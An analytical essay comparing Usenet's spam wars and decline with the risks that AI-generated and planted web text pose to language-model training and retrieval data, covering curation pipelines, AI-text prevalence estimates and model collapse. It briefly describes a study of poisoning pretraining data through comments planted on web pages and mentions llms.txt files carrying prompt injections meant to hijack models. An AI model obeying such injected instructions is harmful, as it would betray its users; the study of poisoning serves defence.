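# What Usenet's Spam Problem Teaches About Protecting AI Training and Retrieval Data

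## Usenet and the open web as shared resources

Usenet is a worldwide discussion system, begun in 1979-80, in which independent servers copy messages to one another. Its users post messages to newsgroups, each of which covers one topic, such as rec.pets.cats for cats or comp.sys.mac.hardware for Macintosh machines. Linus Torvalds announced Linux on Usenet, and Tim Berners-Lee announced the World Wide Web there. From 1994 people with cheap automated posting tools filled it with spam, which on Usenet meant too many copies of substantially the same message, and the volunteers who ran the servers spent years trying out defences. The companies and institutes that build language models now have a related worry. They train their models on text from the open web, and many models also look up pages there to answer questions, but anyone with a language model can add text to the web at very little cost.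 How much Usenet's history helps with this problem depends on how similar the two systems are.

### How Usenet worked

Tom Truscott and Jim Ellis, graduate students at Duke University, conceived Usenet in 1979, and Steven Bellovin, then a student at the nearby University of North Carolina, wrote the first version. Few computers shared a network at the time, so the machines called each other over telephone lines. In *Netnews*, Bellovin (2024) recalled that Duke offered to call any site as often as the site liked if it reimbursed Duke for the calls. Articles spread by flooding, in which each server passed every new article to its neighbours, which passed it on to theirs. Bellovin still thinks flooding was the right choice. The mistake was to forecast one or two articles a day from never more than 100 sites. By the mid-1990s, users were posting over 75 megabytes a day for more than three million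 readers at 80,000 sites, according to the *Usenet News* chapter of the UNIX System Administration Handbook.

Salzenberg (1999) wrote in *What is Usenet?*, an introduction that volunteers regularly reposted for newcomers, that "No person or group has authority over Usenet as a whole." Each administrator controlled only their own site. The closest thing to a government was the "Backbone Cabal", made up mostly of administrators of a few well-connected sites that ran up enormous phone bills relaying other sites' traffic. It broke up after complaints that it lacked legitimacy. Usenet's designers also included no way to prove who had written an article. They knew about public-key cryptography but could not work out how to establish which key belonged to which user, and Bellovin thinks promising false security would have been worse than offering none.

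One posting of Salzenberg's introduction still has its header lines, so its path can be traced from beginning to end. Mark Moraes, a volunteer, posted it to three newsgroups at once on 28 December 1999. *Netnews Architecture and Protocols* (Allbery and Lindsey, 2009), a technical standard, sets out the rules that servers apply at each step. The first server, news.gw.com, had to check that the article was well formed and had a Message-ID, a unique identifier. One of the three groups, news.announce.newusers, was moderated. When a server receives an unapproved article for a moderated group, it emails the article to the moderator instead of publishing it. Moraes had already added the line that marks approval, so the server published the article without emailing it to the moderator.

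From there it travelled by flooding. Each server offered the article to its peers, and each peer looked up the Message-ID in its "history", a record of the articles it had already seen. If the peer found the identifier there, it refused the copy. Otherwise it accepted the article, added its own name to the front of a header line called Path, and offered the article to its own peers, skipping any already named in the Path. The surviving copy went from news.gw.com to a server called panix, then to howland.erols.net, then to two machines at MIT. Copies elsewhere took other routes. The last MIT machine gave the article a local number in each newsgroup (173,790 in news.answers) and kept it for readers to fetch.

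The history check compares only Message-IDs, not the text of articles. When a poster crossposts an article by listing several newsgroups on it, every server stores one copy. When a poster multiposts by sending the same text separately to a thousand newsgroups, each copy has its own Message-ID, so every server accepts a thousand articles. The check kept flooding workable, but it did nothing to stop multiposting, the method spammers used.

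Moraes had asked, in another header line, for the article to expire on 28 January 2000, but each administrator set the limits. The handbook's sample settings keep every article for three to five days, with a default of four for articles that name no date. A server with those settings would have deleted Moraes's article after five days but kept a record of its Message-ID for 14 days to reject late copies. An earlier generation of the software, documented in 1986 in the Unix Programmer's Manual's *expire(8)*, deleted articles after 15 days unless the administrator chose otherwise.

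The reason for the haste was money. Four days of news at 75 megabytes a day took up 300 megabytes, and the handbook advised adding 50%, for a disk partition of 450 megabytes. Traffic was growing by about 50% a year. Sites also commonly paid $20 to $100 a month for their feed. Bellovin's *The Early History of Usenet, Part VIII* (CircleID, 2019) traces many of the major changes in Usenet to the volume of news that sites had to send, receive and store.

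### The commons problem

A commons is a resource that many people use and no single owner controls. In the biologist Garrett Hardin's standard account of how a commons fails, each herder on a shared pasture gains the whole benefit of an extra cow but bears only a fraction of the damage, so every herder adds cows until the grass is gone. Kollock and Smith (1994) applied this reasoning to Usenet in *Managing the Virtual Commons*. They treated bandwidth as the shared resource, meaning both the machines' capacity to carry and store articles and the members' capacity to read them.

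Free riding means benefiting from a shared good without helping to pay for it or maintain it. Kollock and Smith found four ways to do it on Usenet. Members could post long or needless articles while others held back, ask questions and never answer any, post off topic in groups that stayed useful only because most people kept to the subject, or ignore the local manners that everyone else observed.

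Kollock and Smith pointed out that every participant in a Usenet newsgroup sees an offending article, whether there are ten of them or ten thousand, so the total harm grows with the audience while the poster's effort stays the same. Theorists of cooperation usually assume instead that a large group dilutes the harm from any one person, and so expect free riding to get worse as groups grow. Total disk use also grows with the number of sites that carry an article. A three-kilobyte message, about a page of text, would occupy some 240 megabytes across 80,000 sites if all of them carried it, which is more than half the partition that the handbook recommended for a whole site.

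Hardin thought that only a strong outside authority could save a commons. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom disagreed, citing villages that had shared forests, fisheries and irrigation channels for generations. She listed the principles that the successful ones had in common, and Kollock and Smith discussed seven of them.

| Ostrom's principle | Usenet in January 1994, according to Kollock and Smith |
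|---|---|
| Clear boundaries around the group | Weak. Nearly all newsgroups were open to anyone |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Patchy. Many groups wrote their own guide (an "FAQ"), others had no agreed rules |
| Members can change the rules | Largely yes. Members wrote the guides, sometimes one person alone |
| Outside authorities respect the rules | Yes. Governments interfered little |
| Members monitor one another | Yes, at almost no cost |
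| Sanctions that start mild and get heavier | Mostly informal. Heavier ones were rare |
| Cheap ways to settle disputes | None. Quarrels ended when people tired of them |

Misbehaviour on Usenet was easy to see but hard to punish, and this combination matters most for what followed. Anyone reading a newsgroup could see who had misbehaved, usually with an e-mail address attached, and could look up the exact words for some weeks afterwards. Members could insult or parody the offender, and many people told Kollock and Smith that such pressure affected their behaviour. An institution could close the offender's account, but this was rare and there were other ways to get back in. When someone posted a pyramid scheme entitled "MAKE MONEY FAST" to unrelated groups, from rec.motorcycles to alt.astrology, the replies ranged from warnings to abuse, and one participant urged everybody to ignore it until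 the poster got bored.

That kind of pressure works on people who care what the group thinks, or who answer to a boss or a university, as nearly all of the early users did. It has little effect on someone who posts for money and never reads the replies. Boundaries would have helped, but Usenet had few. A reader could put an offender in a "kill file", which hid that person's articles, but would still see other people's replies to them. Kollock and Smith suggested a kill file shared by a whole newsgroup, which did not yet exist. Moderation did work as a boundary where a volunteer was willing to spend the time.

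Kollock and Smith's paper rests on long observation of postings rather than counts, so it is better evidence of the incentives people faced than of how often they gave in to them. It is also probably too hopeful about monitoring. They treated the address on an article as a fair guide to its author, except on the newer anonymous services, but Bellovin's account makes clear that anyone could forge the name of another site. Readers could therefore see the behaviour reliably without always knowing who was behind it.

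### The open web as a source of text for AI

Most open datasets for pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a language model, start from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. The nonprofit of the same name has crawled the web since 2008 and publishes a new crawl about once a month. It reported that its November 2026 crawl contained 2.2 billion pages, or about 420 terabytes of uncompressed content.

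Replying to Allison (2024) in *URL seeds?*, Sebastian Nagel of Common Crawl explained that the crawler samples pages from each registered domain, taking a share that depends on the domain's harmonic centrality. This is the sum, over all other domains, of one divided by the number of links that separate the two. A domain one link away adds 1, one two links away adds a half, and one with no connection adds nothing. Common Crawl considers this measure harder to inflate with link farms than the better-known PageRank. Site owners can also keep the crawler out by adding two lines to robots.txt, the file where they post instructions for crawlers, according to Common Crawl's *Frequently Asked Questions*.

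Developers then turn the pages into a training set, a stage known as data curation. The large commercial developers say little about how they do it, so the open pipelines are the best guide. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, rebuilt one of these, the pipeline behind the Allen Institute for AI's Dolma 3 dataset, to find out whether comments that an attacker plants on web pages can get through it (a small fraction can). After the crawl itself, the steps are these:

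1. Text extraction. A program strips each page down to plain text and discards menus and other boilerplate.
2. Rule-based filters. These drop pages from blocked addresses and pages with the wrong length, odd word lengths, too many symbols or too much repetition.
3. Language filter. A classifier must give the page a probability above 0.65 of being English, and the page must contain at least two very common English words.
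4. Quality filter. A second classifier scores the page, and the pass mark varies with the topic.
5. Deduplication. Software removes repeated copies of the same document.

The finished datasets still come overwhelmingly from the open web. Common Crawl supplies 97% of the documents in Dolma 3 and all of those in DCLM and FineWeb, two other widely used open datasets. Wikipedia makes up 0.067% of Dolma 3.

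Web text also reaches models by a quicker route, retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a model answers a question using documents fetched when someone asks it. The operator either uses a web search engine or builds an index, usually by cutting documents into passages and storing each with a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a question comes in, the software finds the passages that match it best and gives them to the model along with the question. Because the model does not need retraining, a new page can affect answers as soon as the index includes it, and it stops affecting them once the operator removes the page.

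The open web has free riders too. Common Crawl gives its archive away, relies mainly on one family foundation for money and on Amazon for hosting, and has about 18 staff. It cites a Mozilla Foundation study finding that at least 64% of 47 language models from 2019 to 2023 used filtered versions of its data. Site owners also pay to serve every page that a crawler fetches. In *chore(default-config): allowlist common crawl*, Iaso changed a tool that blocks AI crawlers so that it lets Common Crawl through, reasoning that other scrapers could then take its copy instead of fetching the pages again. But the scarce resource is now the reliability of the text, rather than disk or bandwidth, and spammers can use it up. As on a shared pasture, the person who publishes a false or worthless page keeps the gain, while everyone who trains on the web or retrieves from it shares the damage.

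### Where the two systems differ

On Usenet the poster chose where an article went, and flooding took it to every server that carried those newsgroups. Allbery and Lindsey's standard obliges no server to accept any article, but somebody had to decide to refuse it. With a crawl, the operator chooses which pages to collect. A spammer who puts up a million pages on a new domain that nobody links to has no guarantee that the crawler will take more than a handful. This helps the defender, but the operator picks pages largely by the standing of the domain, before seeing what is on them. Many well-connected sites let strangers write comments, so a spammer can benefit from a site's standing by posting there.

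Usenet servers usually deleted spam within days or weeks, along with everything else, although a machine at MIT archived the newsgroups' FAQs and commercial servers today hold years of articles. Volunteers who wanted to spare readers from a spam run therefore had to act fast. Common Crawl adds new files to its archive without altering the old ones, so a planted page captured in 2026 will still be there for a developer who builds a dataset in 2030. Many pages also enter the archive repeatedly. According to Common Crawl's *June 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* (2026), only 479 million of that month's 2.1 billion pages had addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Developers can go back and run a better filter over an old crawl, but this doesn't help a model that has already trained on a planted page.

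Usenet's servers moved articles around as strings of bytes, and people read them. Monitoring therefore took little extra work, because the people who suffered from an off-topic article also noticed it and complained, as motorcyclists did about a pyramid scheme in rec.motorcycles. Many of the web's readers are now programs. Graf and colleagues describe the "readers" of planted text as crawlers and, eventually, language models. Some site owners already write for language models. In its July 2026 crawl, Common Crawl examined 584,107 llms.txt files, which sites publish for language models to read. A plugin had produced two thirds of them, and a few contained prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack any model that reads the file. When only a crawler fetches a page, no person sees it and complains, so developers who want the monitoring that Usenet's members did for free have to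 build it and pay for it.

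## How spam grew on Usenet and how far it explains the decline

The first Usenet posting that people called spam came from ARMM, a program Richard Depew wrote to cancel articles from anonymous-posting sites automatically. On the night of 31 March 1993, it mistook its own control messages for anonymous articles and answered each one with another. The *ARMM* entry in the Jargon File, a glossary of programmers' slang, reports that this produced over 200 messages in news.admin.policy, a group for administrators, each with longer headers than the last. *Reflections on the 25th Anniversary of Spam* (Templeton, 2003) dates the first use of the word for a Usenet posting to that day.

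Deliberate mass posting began the following winter. On 18 January 1994 Clarence Thomas, a system administrator at Andrews University, sent a religious tract titled "Global Alert for All: Jesus is Coming Soon" to newsgroups across Usenet. Around the same time, a program using the name Serdar Argic posted tens of thousands of copies of a political text about the Armenian genocide. Neither message was commercial, which helps explain why Usenet defines spam by the number of copies, regardless of content.

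The first famous advertisement followed on 12 April 1994. Laurence Canter and Martha Siegel, married immigration lawyers in Arizona, offered help with the lottery for US green cards, which anyone could enter by mailing a postcard with a name and address. They hired a programmer to write a script that posted the advertisement separately to each newsgroup, so someone who followed twenty groups could see it twenty times. If they had crossposted it, most newsreader programs would have shown it once and then marked it as read everywhere. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* puts the number of groups at 5,500, while EmailCloud's *1993*, a looser popular history, puts it at over 6,000. Sites carried different groups, so the number of copies probably varied from site to site.

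Readers sent the couple thousands of angry messages, enough to crash the computer that delivered their mail, and one Australian sent 1,000 phony requests for information a day. After three days their provider, Internet Direct of Phoenix, closed the account. Netcom, another provider, also shut Canter out, citing his public plans to keep advertising and to sell the same service to others. The couple claimed to have made over $100,000. If so, each newsgroup brought in about $18, and posting to another thousand would have cost them almost nothing.

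Readers themselves spread "MAKE MONEY FAST", a pyramid scheme that Kollock and Smith saw arrive in unrelated groups. The text told each reader to add their name to a list and repost the letter, so a provider that closed one account stopped only one of many posters.

By the late 1990s some people were flooding newsgroups to wreck them. Unlike advertisers, who needed newsgroups to keep their readers, they wanted to drive readers away. They posted masses of nonsense under the forged names of a group's regular members, a practice called "sporgery" (spam plus forgery). The best-known target was alt.religion.scientology, which became almost unreadable without heavy filtering. Forgery also made kill files less useful, because a reader who blocked the name on a nonsense article also blocked the real person.

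### How much of the traffic was spam

The most quoted figures come from two people who spent their time deleting spam. On 1 August 1997, a loose coalition of administrators began a Usenet Death Penalty against UUNET, a large access provider, cancelling everything its dial-up customers posted. CNN's *Spamming Leads to UUNET 'Death Penalty'* (1997) gives a breakdown of that day's traffic from one of those administrators, whose system had just handled a million messages for the first time. Of those messages, 40% were spam, 40% were cancel messages and 20% were legitimate.

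Volunteers were sending about one cancel message for every spam message, so the defence put about as many messages on the network as the abuse did. Excluding cancels, two in every three articles were spam. Readers on servers that obeyed cancels would have missed much of it.

The second estimate, from April 1998, matches the 1997 figure. Chris Lewis, a Canadian security consultant who at his peak cancelled 250,000 messages a month, told Glave in *Campaign sends tsunami at growing spam problem* that spam and cancels together made up as much as 80% of the text crossing Usenet. But both sources had reason to stress how bad things were, since Lewis was explaining why he and about 40 other volunteers had just stopped cancelling, and the 1997 administrator was justifying the action against UUNET. Neither figure comes from a sample that an outsider could check. The mix also varied between servers,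 depending on which groups each carried and how much its neighbours had already filtered out, and 1 August 1997 was a record day by the administrator's account.

NewsDemon, a company that sells Usenet access, provides one rough check on the volume. Its published history of the daily feed lists 554,000 posts for 1998, only about half of the administrator's million. But if NewsDemon left out cancel messages, the comparable number for August 1997 is 600,000, which is fairly close. There is no such check on the split between spam and legitimate articles.

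Templeton, a longtime Usenet user, had once heard administrators revile the idea of cancelling other people's articles. In 2003 he wrote that people now found they could not use Usenet without such cancellations. This is one person's impression, but he had no obvious stake in the size of the problem.

### Providers and universities leave

American internet providers began to drop Usenet in the mid-2000s, and universities followed. Computerworld's *Usenet* (2008) covers what the large providers did up to autumn of that year. Melon Farmers' *Usenet Censorship* (2009) relays AT&T's final notice. The university dates come from Stanford Computer Science, Duke Today (2010) and, for Cambridge, Brooks (2010).

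| Date | Operator | What it dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 2005 | AOL | All Usenet access |
| Summer 2008 | Time Warner Cable | All Usenet access |
| Summer 2008 | Sprint | The whole alt.* hierarchy |
| Summer 2008 | Verizon | Everything except the "Big 8", the main managed hierarchies |
| July 2008 | AT&T | The alt.binaries.* groups |
| September 2008 (announced) | Comcast | All Usenet access |
| About 15 July 2009 | AT&T | All remaining access |
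| 1 September 2009 | Stanford University | Its main server; a computer science server ran until 1 September 2020 |
| May 2010 (reported) | Duke University | Its server |
| August 2010 | University of Cambridge | Its server |

The cluster in 2008 has an obvious trigger. On 10 June Andrew Cuomo, then attorney general of New York, announced agreements with Verizon, Time Warner Cable and Sprint to remove child sexual abuse images from their servers, according to the California Attorney General's office's *Governor And Attorney General Call On Internet Service Providers*. Cuomo's investigators had found such images in 88 newsgroups, out of more than 100,000 according to the OpenNet Initiative's *Whack-a-Mole in New York*. The digital-rights group EFF put the share at 0.5% of the active groups in alt.*. Yet Sprint dropped the entire alt.* hierarchy, including alt.adoption and alt.horology, a group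 about clocks and timekeeping. EFF added that the cuts would not stop offenders, who could still reach the same groups on other companies' servers.

Nixon, of the volunteer Big-8 Management Board, which looks after Usenet's main hierarchies, told Computerworld that providers used the investigation as an excuse to drop a service that lost them money. The expense came from binaries, which are films, music, software and pictures that people posted to newsgroups as encoded files. Nixon thought binaries used more than 99% of the resources Usenet consumed.

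NewsDemon's figures fit this. Between 1998 and 2009, the number of posts a day rose about 26-fold, from 554,000 to 14.6 million, but the feed grew almost 400-fold, from 12 gibibytes a day to 4.65 tebibytes. The average post therefore grew from roughly 23 kilobytes to 350. Text spam was small by comparison. At three kilobytes each, the 400,000 spam articles of August 1997 would fill 1.2 gigabytes, about a tenth of a day's feed in 1998 and a four-thousandth of one in 2009. Because flooding delivered every file to every server that carried the group, a provider paid for the films whether or not its own customers wanted them.

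Duke, where Truscott and Ellis had conceived Usenet, retired its server because of "low usage and rising costs", and its IT department got a handful of calls about it. Staff mentioned blogs, Facebook and Twitter as easier ways to communicate. The recorded reasons for these departures are mostly money, falling use and legal pressure. Spam may have added to the work of running a server, but it was a minor part of the cost.

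### The last floods, through Google Groups

As providers left, Google Groups became the main way for ordinary users to reach Usenet. Google had taken over a large Usenet archive in 2001 and let people, including spammers, read and post to newsgroups from a web browser, without newsreader software or a subscription to a server.

By 2023 administrators of the remaining servers were publishing new blocklists against spam. A guide for those administrators by the pseudonymous faq (2024), in *[DOC] NoCeM* lists six publishers of NoCeM notices, which are signed lists of unwanted articles that each server may apply or ignore. One publisher opened its list to the public on 5 June 2023. Eternal September, a free text server, started its own on 25 September against advertisements for drugs, cards and casinos arriving from Google Groups. A third had a category only for a flood of Thai posts from Google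 Groups. Eternal September also listed "bot generated pseudo discussions", which it traced to other sources. These posts imitated conversation instead of repeating an advertisement.

Google Groups stopped supporting Usenet on 22 February 2024. People can no longer use it to post to Usenet or read new articles, and Google no longer exchanges articles with other servers, although the old ones remain searchable. In its explanation, Google first cited users' move to social media and web forums, then said that much of the remaining traffic was spam or binary files, which Google Groups did not support. Google did not mention how much of the spam was coming through its own gateway. The decision closed the route that spammers had been using, but ZKM's *Network Shutdown* describes Google Groups as the last major free gateway between the web and Usenet. Anyone who wants to take part now has to find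 a newsreader program and a server.

### Did spam cause the decline?

Usenet kept growing for several years after Lewis made his estimate in 1998, which makes it hard to blame its decline on spam alone. In *Tools For Navigating Large Social Cyberspaces*, members of Microsoft's Netscan project, which had collected message headers since 1996, counted at least 8 million participants and more than 150 million messages in 2000. They complained that newsgroups "silt up with commercial messages, fraud, and gibberish", but another of the project's reports, *Treemap Visualizations of Newsgroups* (2016), with data up to July 2001, describes Usenet as "growing".

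Posting seems to have peaked between 2001 and 2003, at least in the places where someone has counted:

- Abbasi (2009), in *Simple analysis of comp.text.tex traffic from January 1991 to December 2009*, found that this group, for users of the typesetting system TeX, averaged about 2,500 posts a month in 2001-2003 and shrank afterwards.
- Rinaldi, Varvara and Patti (2026), in *Testimole-Conversational*, collected 89 million posts from Italian newsgroups and 468 million from Italian web forums. Usenet text peaked in 2003, forums overtook it around 2004, and forum text peaked in 2008.
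- McGlohon and Hurst (2009), in *Considering the Sources*, gathered 37 million articles from nearly 200 political newsgroups. Posting fell between 2004 and 2008 in most of them, although the American election of 2004 had inflated the starting point.

Usenet's decline began about five years after the highest reported spam levels, which makes it hard to treat spam as the main cause, despite some weaknesses in this argument. If spam had driven people out directly, we would expect the decline to start around 1997 or 1998. However, Netscan's message count includes spam, and forged names may have inflated its count of participants. The number of people online was also rising so quickly that Usenet could gain users every year and still lose ground to the web. Volunteers may also have delayed the damage by cancelling spam, which kept most of it out of readers' sight.

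Providers made their large cuts too late to have started the decline. By the time Cuomo's agreements appeared in June 2008, Italian forums had been ahead of Italian newsgroups for about four years, and Time Warner Cable's customers had plenty of other places to talk. The cuts must have sped up the decline, since new users no longer got Usenet with an internet subscription. For the same reason, the cost of binaries better explains why companies stopped carrying newsgroups than why people stopped writing in them.

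The influx of newcomers seems to have come too early to explain Usenet's decline. Each autumn had brought students who needed to learn the local manners, and once commercial services such as AOL connected their customers, new users arrived all year. Longtime users called the period after September 1993 "Eternal September". There is some support for their complaint. When the Netscan team had 22 regular readers rate 309 authors, the readers tended to prefer people who returned to the same group often. But the newcomers arrived in the mid-1990s and accounted for most of Usenet's growth. They may have weakened the informal discipline that Kollock and Smith observed, without making the system smaller.

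The rise of web forums best matches the timing of Usenet's decline. A forum sits on one server with one owner, who can require registration, delete messages, and warn or ban people, and its members need only a browser. The blog post *why did usenet fail* (2023) blames user experience: Usenet was hard to set up, full of jargon, and had no way to keep trolls out through moderation. Reddit is often named as the successor, and Inbar's *net news* (2026) says it has mostly taken over Usenet's niche. But Reddit launched in 2005, when posting was already falling, so independent forums must have caused the early decline.

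Some people presumably moved to forums because somebody there deleted the spam, so for them spam and forums are part of the same explanation. The Italian newsgroups offer a partial test of whether controlling abuse could keep people on Usenet. A volunteer group, the GCN, ran the it.* hierarchy with stricter rules than most of Usenet had. Each newsgroup needed a charter, users could crosspost an article to at most ten groups, and binaries were allowed only in designated groups with mandatory moderation. The GCN also experimented with programs that automatically rejected articles crossposted too widely. Forums still overtook Italian Usenet, which suggests that moderate control over abuse was not enough to keep people, although most Italian newsgroups had no moderator.

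The test is weak. Rinaldi and colleagues did not measure spam. They favoured large forums and excluded those containing only spam. They also point out that many old forums have vanished from the web, so forums may have overtaken newsgroups before 2004. They do not know what share of all Italian discussion they captured.

The decline also varied between newsgroups. it.politica, the largest group in the Italian collection, grew between 2004 and 2008 while most of McGlohon and Hurst's other political groups were losing posts. A cause that affected all of Usenet at once, as spam did, can't easily explain this difference unless spammers hit some groups much harder than others. McGlohon and Hurst left the reason open. McGlohon (2008), in *The end of Usenet?*, had also fitted a straight line to the falling totals and found that it reached zero around July 2014, but warned that the margin of error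 was huge. In January 2024 an FAQ still advised administrators that the more aggressive filters could look like censorship in fr.soc.politique, a French politics group.

Separating spam from the other causes would require counts of spam and of genuine posters in the same newsgroups over the same years, preferably in both moderated and unmoderated groups on similar subjects. None of these researchers collected both counts, so the most defensible view is that spam was a contributing cause. It used up volunteers' time and gave people a reason to prefer forums with an owner, but cheaper and easier alternatives would probably have drawn most of them away anyway. The contributors kept writing, but in places where a single owner decided who could post, which matters to anyone who depends on openly available text.

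### In what sense Usenet collapsed

Usenet still works. Servers exchange articles under the same rules as before, companies sell access to binaries, and free servers such as Eternal September carry the text groups. Usenet carried hundreds of times more data in 2009 than at the height of the spam wars. The Netscan researchers found that even in its best years, as many as two thirds of all newsgroups had little or no activity.

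Usenet lost its position as the place where the general public went to discuss things in writing. In 1995, an internet connection or a university account usually came with access to newsgroups. By 2010 most of the large American providers had stopped offering them, and after February 2024 there was no easy way to reach them through the web. Most remaining users already know what Usenet is.

Researchers still collect Usenet's text, though its audience has shrunk. Shaoul and Westbury (2013), in *A reduced redundancy USENET corpus (2005-2011)*, gathered 30 billion words that people and programs posted while Usenet was supposedly dying. After they removed quoted passages and every paragraph that occurred more than twice, 7 billion words remained. Much of the removed text was people quoting one another, so the reduction does not measure spam. Rinaldi and colleagues have now collected another 7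 billion words from Italian newsgroups, partly as pretraining data for language models.

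## AI-generated text in training data

Usenet's administrators defined spam by repetition, so they could measure it with programs that counted copies. AI-generated texts are rarely word-for-word copies of one another, so to estimate how much of a web crawl is AI-generated, researchers have to use detectors, which are programs that predict from patterns in the wording whether a language model wrote a text. They then have to allow for the detectors' mistakes.

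### How much of the web it makes up

Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots dated January 2019 to August 2026. They estimate that 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited. The share was close to zero before 2022. It grew by 4.6 percentage points a year between February 2023 and January 2025, and by 8.1 points a year after that. These figures leave out pages with fewer than 500 characters of main text, such as those holding a single short post, and anything behind a login.

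The team measured false alarms by running its detectors on 30 snapshots from before 2022, when almost nobody was publishing AI-generated text, and counting every flagged page as a mistake. In a sample of 20,100 of these pages, the main detector (the open version of Pangram) flagged 1,593. A newer commercial version flagged two, neither of which was among the 1,593. The team measured misses by testing the detectors on texts it knew language models had written. The open version caught about 72% of the English texts but only 36% of those in other languages.

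A detector that catches a share s of AI pages and wrongly flags a share f of human ones will flag p × s + (1 − p) × f of all pages, where p is the true share of AI pages. Anyone who knows s and f can therefore work out p from the share flagged. Visokay and colleagues used a more elaborate version of this method, with error rates that vary by language, page length and type of site. The weak point is s, because nobody can measure it on real web pages, and most of the test texts for the main detector came from models of around 2023.

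AI text was more common on domains with a low PageRank, a score that rises when other high-scoring domains link to a domain. On the highest-ranked domains, about 900 platforms and institutions such as WordPress.org and the European Union, 11.6% of pages contained AI text. On the lowest-ranked, which include small businesses, local clubs and personal sites, 27.5% did. The two lowest of the six PageRank tiers produced nearly four fifths of the total increase since the end of 2021. AI text appeared on 33% of English-only pages and 17% of pages with no English, and on 29.5% of .com pages and about 6% of .edu and .gov pages.

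Other recent counts range from 10% to 50%. Bestvater, Smith and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center essay *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*, found signs of AI authorship on 10% of English pages in July 2026. Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, found that by mid-2025 about 35% of English websites newly saved by the Internet Archive were AI-generated or AI-assisted. *AI Now Writes as Many Online Articles as Humans*, by the marketing firm Graphite, puts the AI-written share of new English articles at 50%.

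| Study | Pages counted | Treatment of detector output | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visokay and colleagues | Pages of any age and language, August 2026 | Corrected for errors | 24% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | English pages of any age, July 2026 | Raw | 10% |
| Bestvater and colleagues | The subset dated after ChatGPT's release | Raw | 35% |
| Dolezal and colleagues | Newly archived English websites, mid-2025 | Raw | 35% |
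| Graphite | English articles published in early 2026 | Average of three detectors | 50% |

The estimates differ mostly because of the age of the pages they count. A crawl mixes this week's pages with pages from 2012, which no chatbot can have written. Pew's figure rises from 10% to 35% when pages older than ChatGPT are excluded, although only 10% to 15% of pages carry a publication date, according to Pew's methodology. Graphite narrowed the count further, to pages marked up as articles, a kind of page companies produce in bulk to attract visitors.

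Graphite found that the AI-written share of new articles had stayed near 50% since early 2025, while Visokay and colleagues found growth speeding up. Both findings can be true, because adding new articles that are half AI-written keeps raising the AI share of a total that is only a quarter AI-written. The two also define AI text differently. Many people now use AI to outline, draft or edit, as Axios noted in *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026). Visokay and colleagues count an AI-edited page as AI text, but Graphite counts an article only when most of it looks AI-written.

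The hardest gap to explain is between Pew's 10% and the 33% that Visokay and colleagues report for English-only pages a month later, since both started from Common Crawl and the same open detector. Pew reported raw counts. If its detector also missed 28% of AI pages, the true figure would be about 13%. Visokay and colleagues dropped the roughly 42% of captures with too little text. Making the same exclusion would raise Pew's figure to about 22% if none of the dropped pages contained AI writing. Some of the remaining gap may come from the text each team gave the detector. Pew used all the words on the page, which normally include menus, while the other team first extracted the main text. Until someone runs both methods on the same pages, the English figure for mid-2026 is uncertain by a factor of about three. Even the highest of these estimates is far below the 90% of online content that a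 2022 Europol report expected to be AI-generated by 2026, according to Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025).

How AI text differs from human text matters more to a model developer than how much of it there is. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written websites were 33% more similar to one another in meaning than other websites were. They found no significant rise in factual errors in months with more AI text, but they had only 33 monthly samples, so they could have missed a modest rise.

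### Model collapse

Model collapse is the loss of quality or variety in models trained repeatedly on model output. Ilia Shumailov and colleagues introduced the term in 2023 and published the work in *Nature* in 2024, as *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*. They further trained OPT-125M, a small language model, on Wikipedia text, had it generate new text, trained the next model on that text alone, and repeated the cycle. According to *Position*, a 2025 survey of this literature by Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, the models first got worse at predicting real text, then partly recovered and levelled off at 12.5% to 50% worse than the first model. Later generations also began writing things that the original model would never have produced.

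Part of the loss comes from sampling. Suppose one sentence in 10,000 mentions a rare breed of dog, and a model that has learned this frequency perfectly writes 5,000 sentences to train its successor. More often than not, none of them will mention the breed, so neither the successor nor any model after it will have anything to learn it from. *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse* (2025) explains that limits on what a model can represent and flaws in its training add further errors.

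In that experiment, each round of synthetic text replaced the one before. The web doesn't work like that, because AI text piles up next to what people have already written. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared the two situations. For the mathematics they used linear regression, in which a model estimates d unknown coefficients from T data points that carry random noise of variance σ². The first model, which trains on real data, has an average error of E = σ²d / (T − d − 1) when the inputs are standardised. Each later model learns from data that its predecessor generated, again T points a round. After n rounds the error is:

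- n × E if each round's data replace the previous data;
- E × (1 + 1/2² + 1/3² + … + 1/n²) if each round's data join the pile.

The sum in the second formula never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.645, so accumulating data never raises the error by more than 64.5%. After ten rounds, accumulating has raised the error by 55%, while replacing has made it ten times as large. By round n, the new batch makes up only 1/n of the accumulated data, so its noise moves the estimate 1/n as far and adds 1/n² as much squared error. Dey and Donoho (2024), in *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse*, found the same ceiling in a wider family of statistical models. The ceiling depends on keeping the original data. If developers instead discarded the old data and generated n times as much synthetic text in round n, the terms would shrink only as 1/n, and the total would grow without limit, though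 slowly.

Experiments with language models gave the same result. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained models of 9 million to 125 million parameters on a set of simple children's stories. When they replaced the originals with synthetic stories, each generation of models predicted real stories worse than the last. When they added synthetic stories to the originals instead, performance held steady or improved. The "real" stories were themselves written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the test is better evidence about repeated copying than about human writing. With images of faces, adding synthetic data to the originals slowed the damage but did not stop it, and the later models no longer seemed to generate details such as glasses.

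Although the error has a ceiling, it stands at 1.55 E after ten rounds with synthetic data, whereas ten rounds of fresh human data would have cut it to a tenth of E. The nine extra synthetic rounds have not reduced the error. The linear model is an extreme case, since it assumes that people stop writing altogether. It is more useful to ask what happens when new data are partly human.

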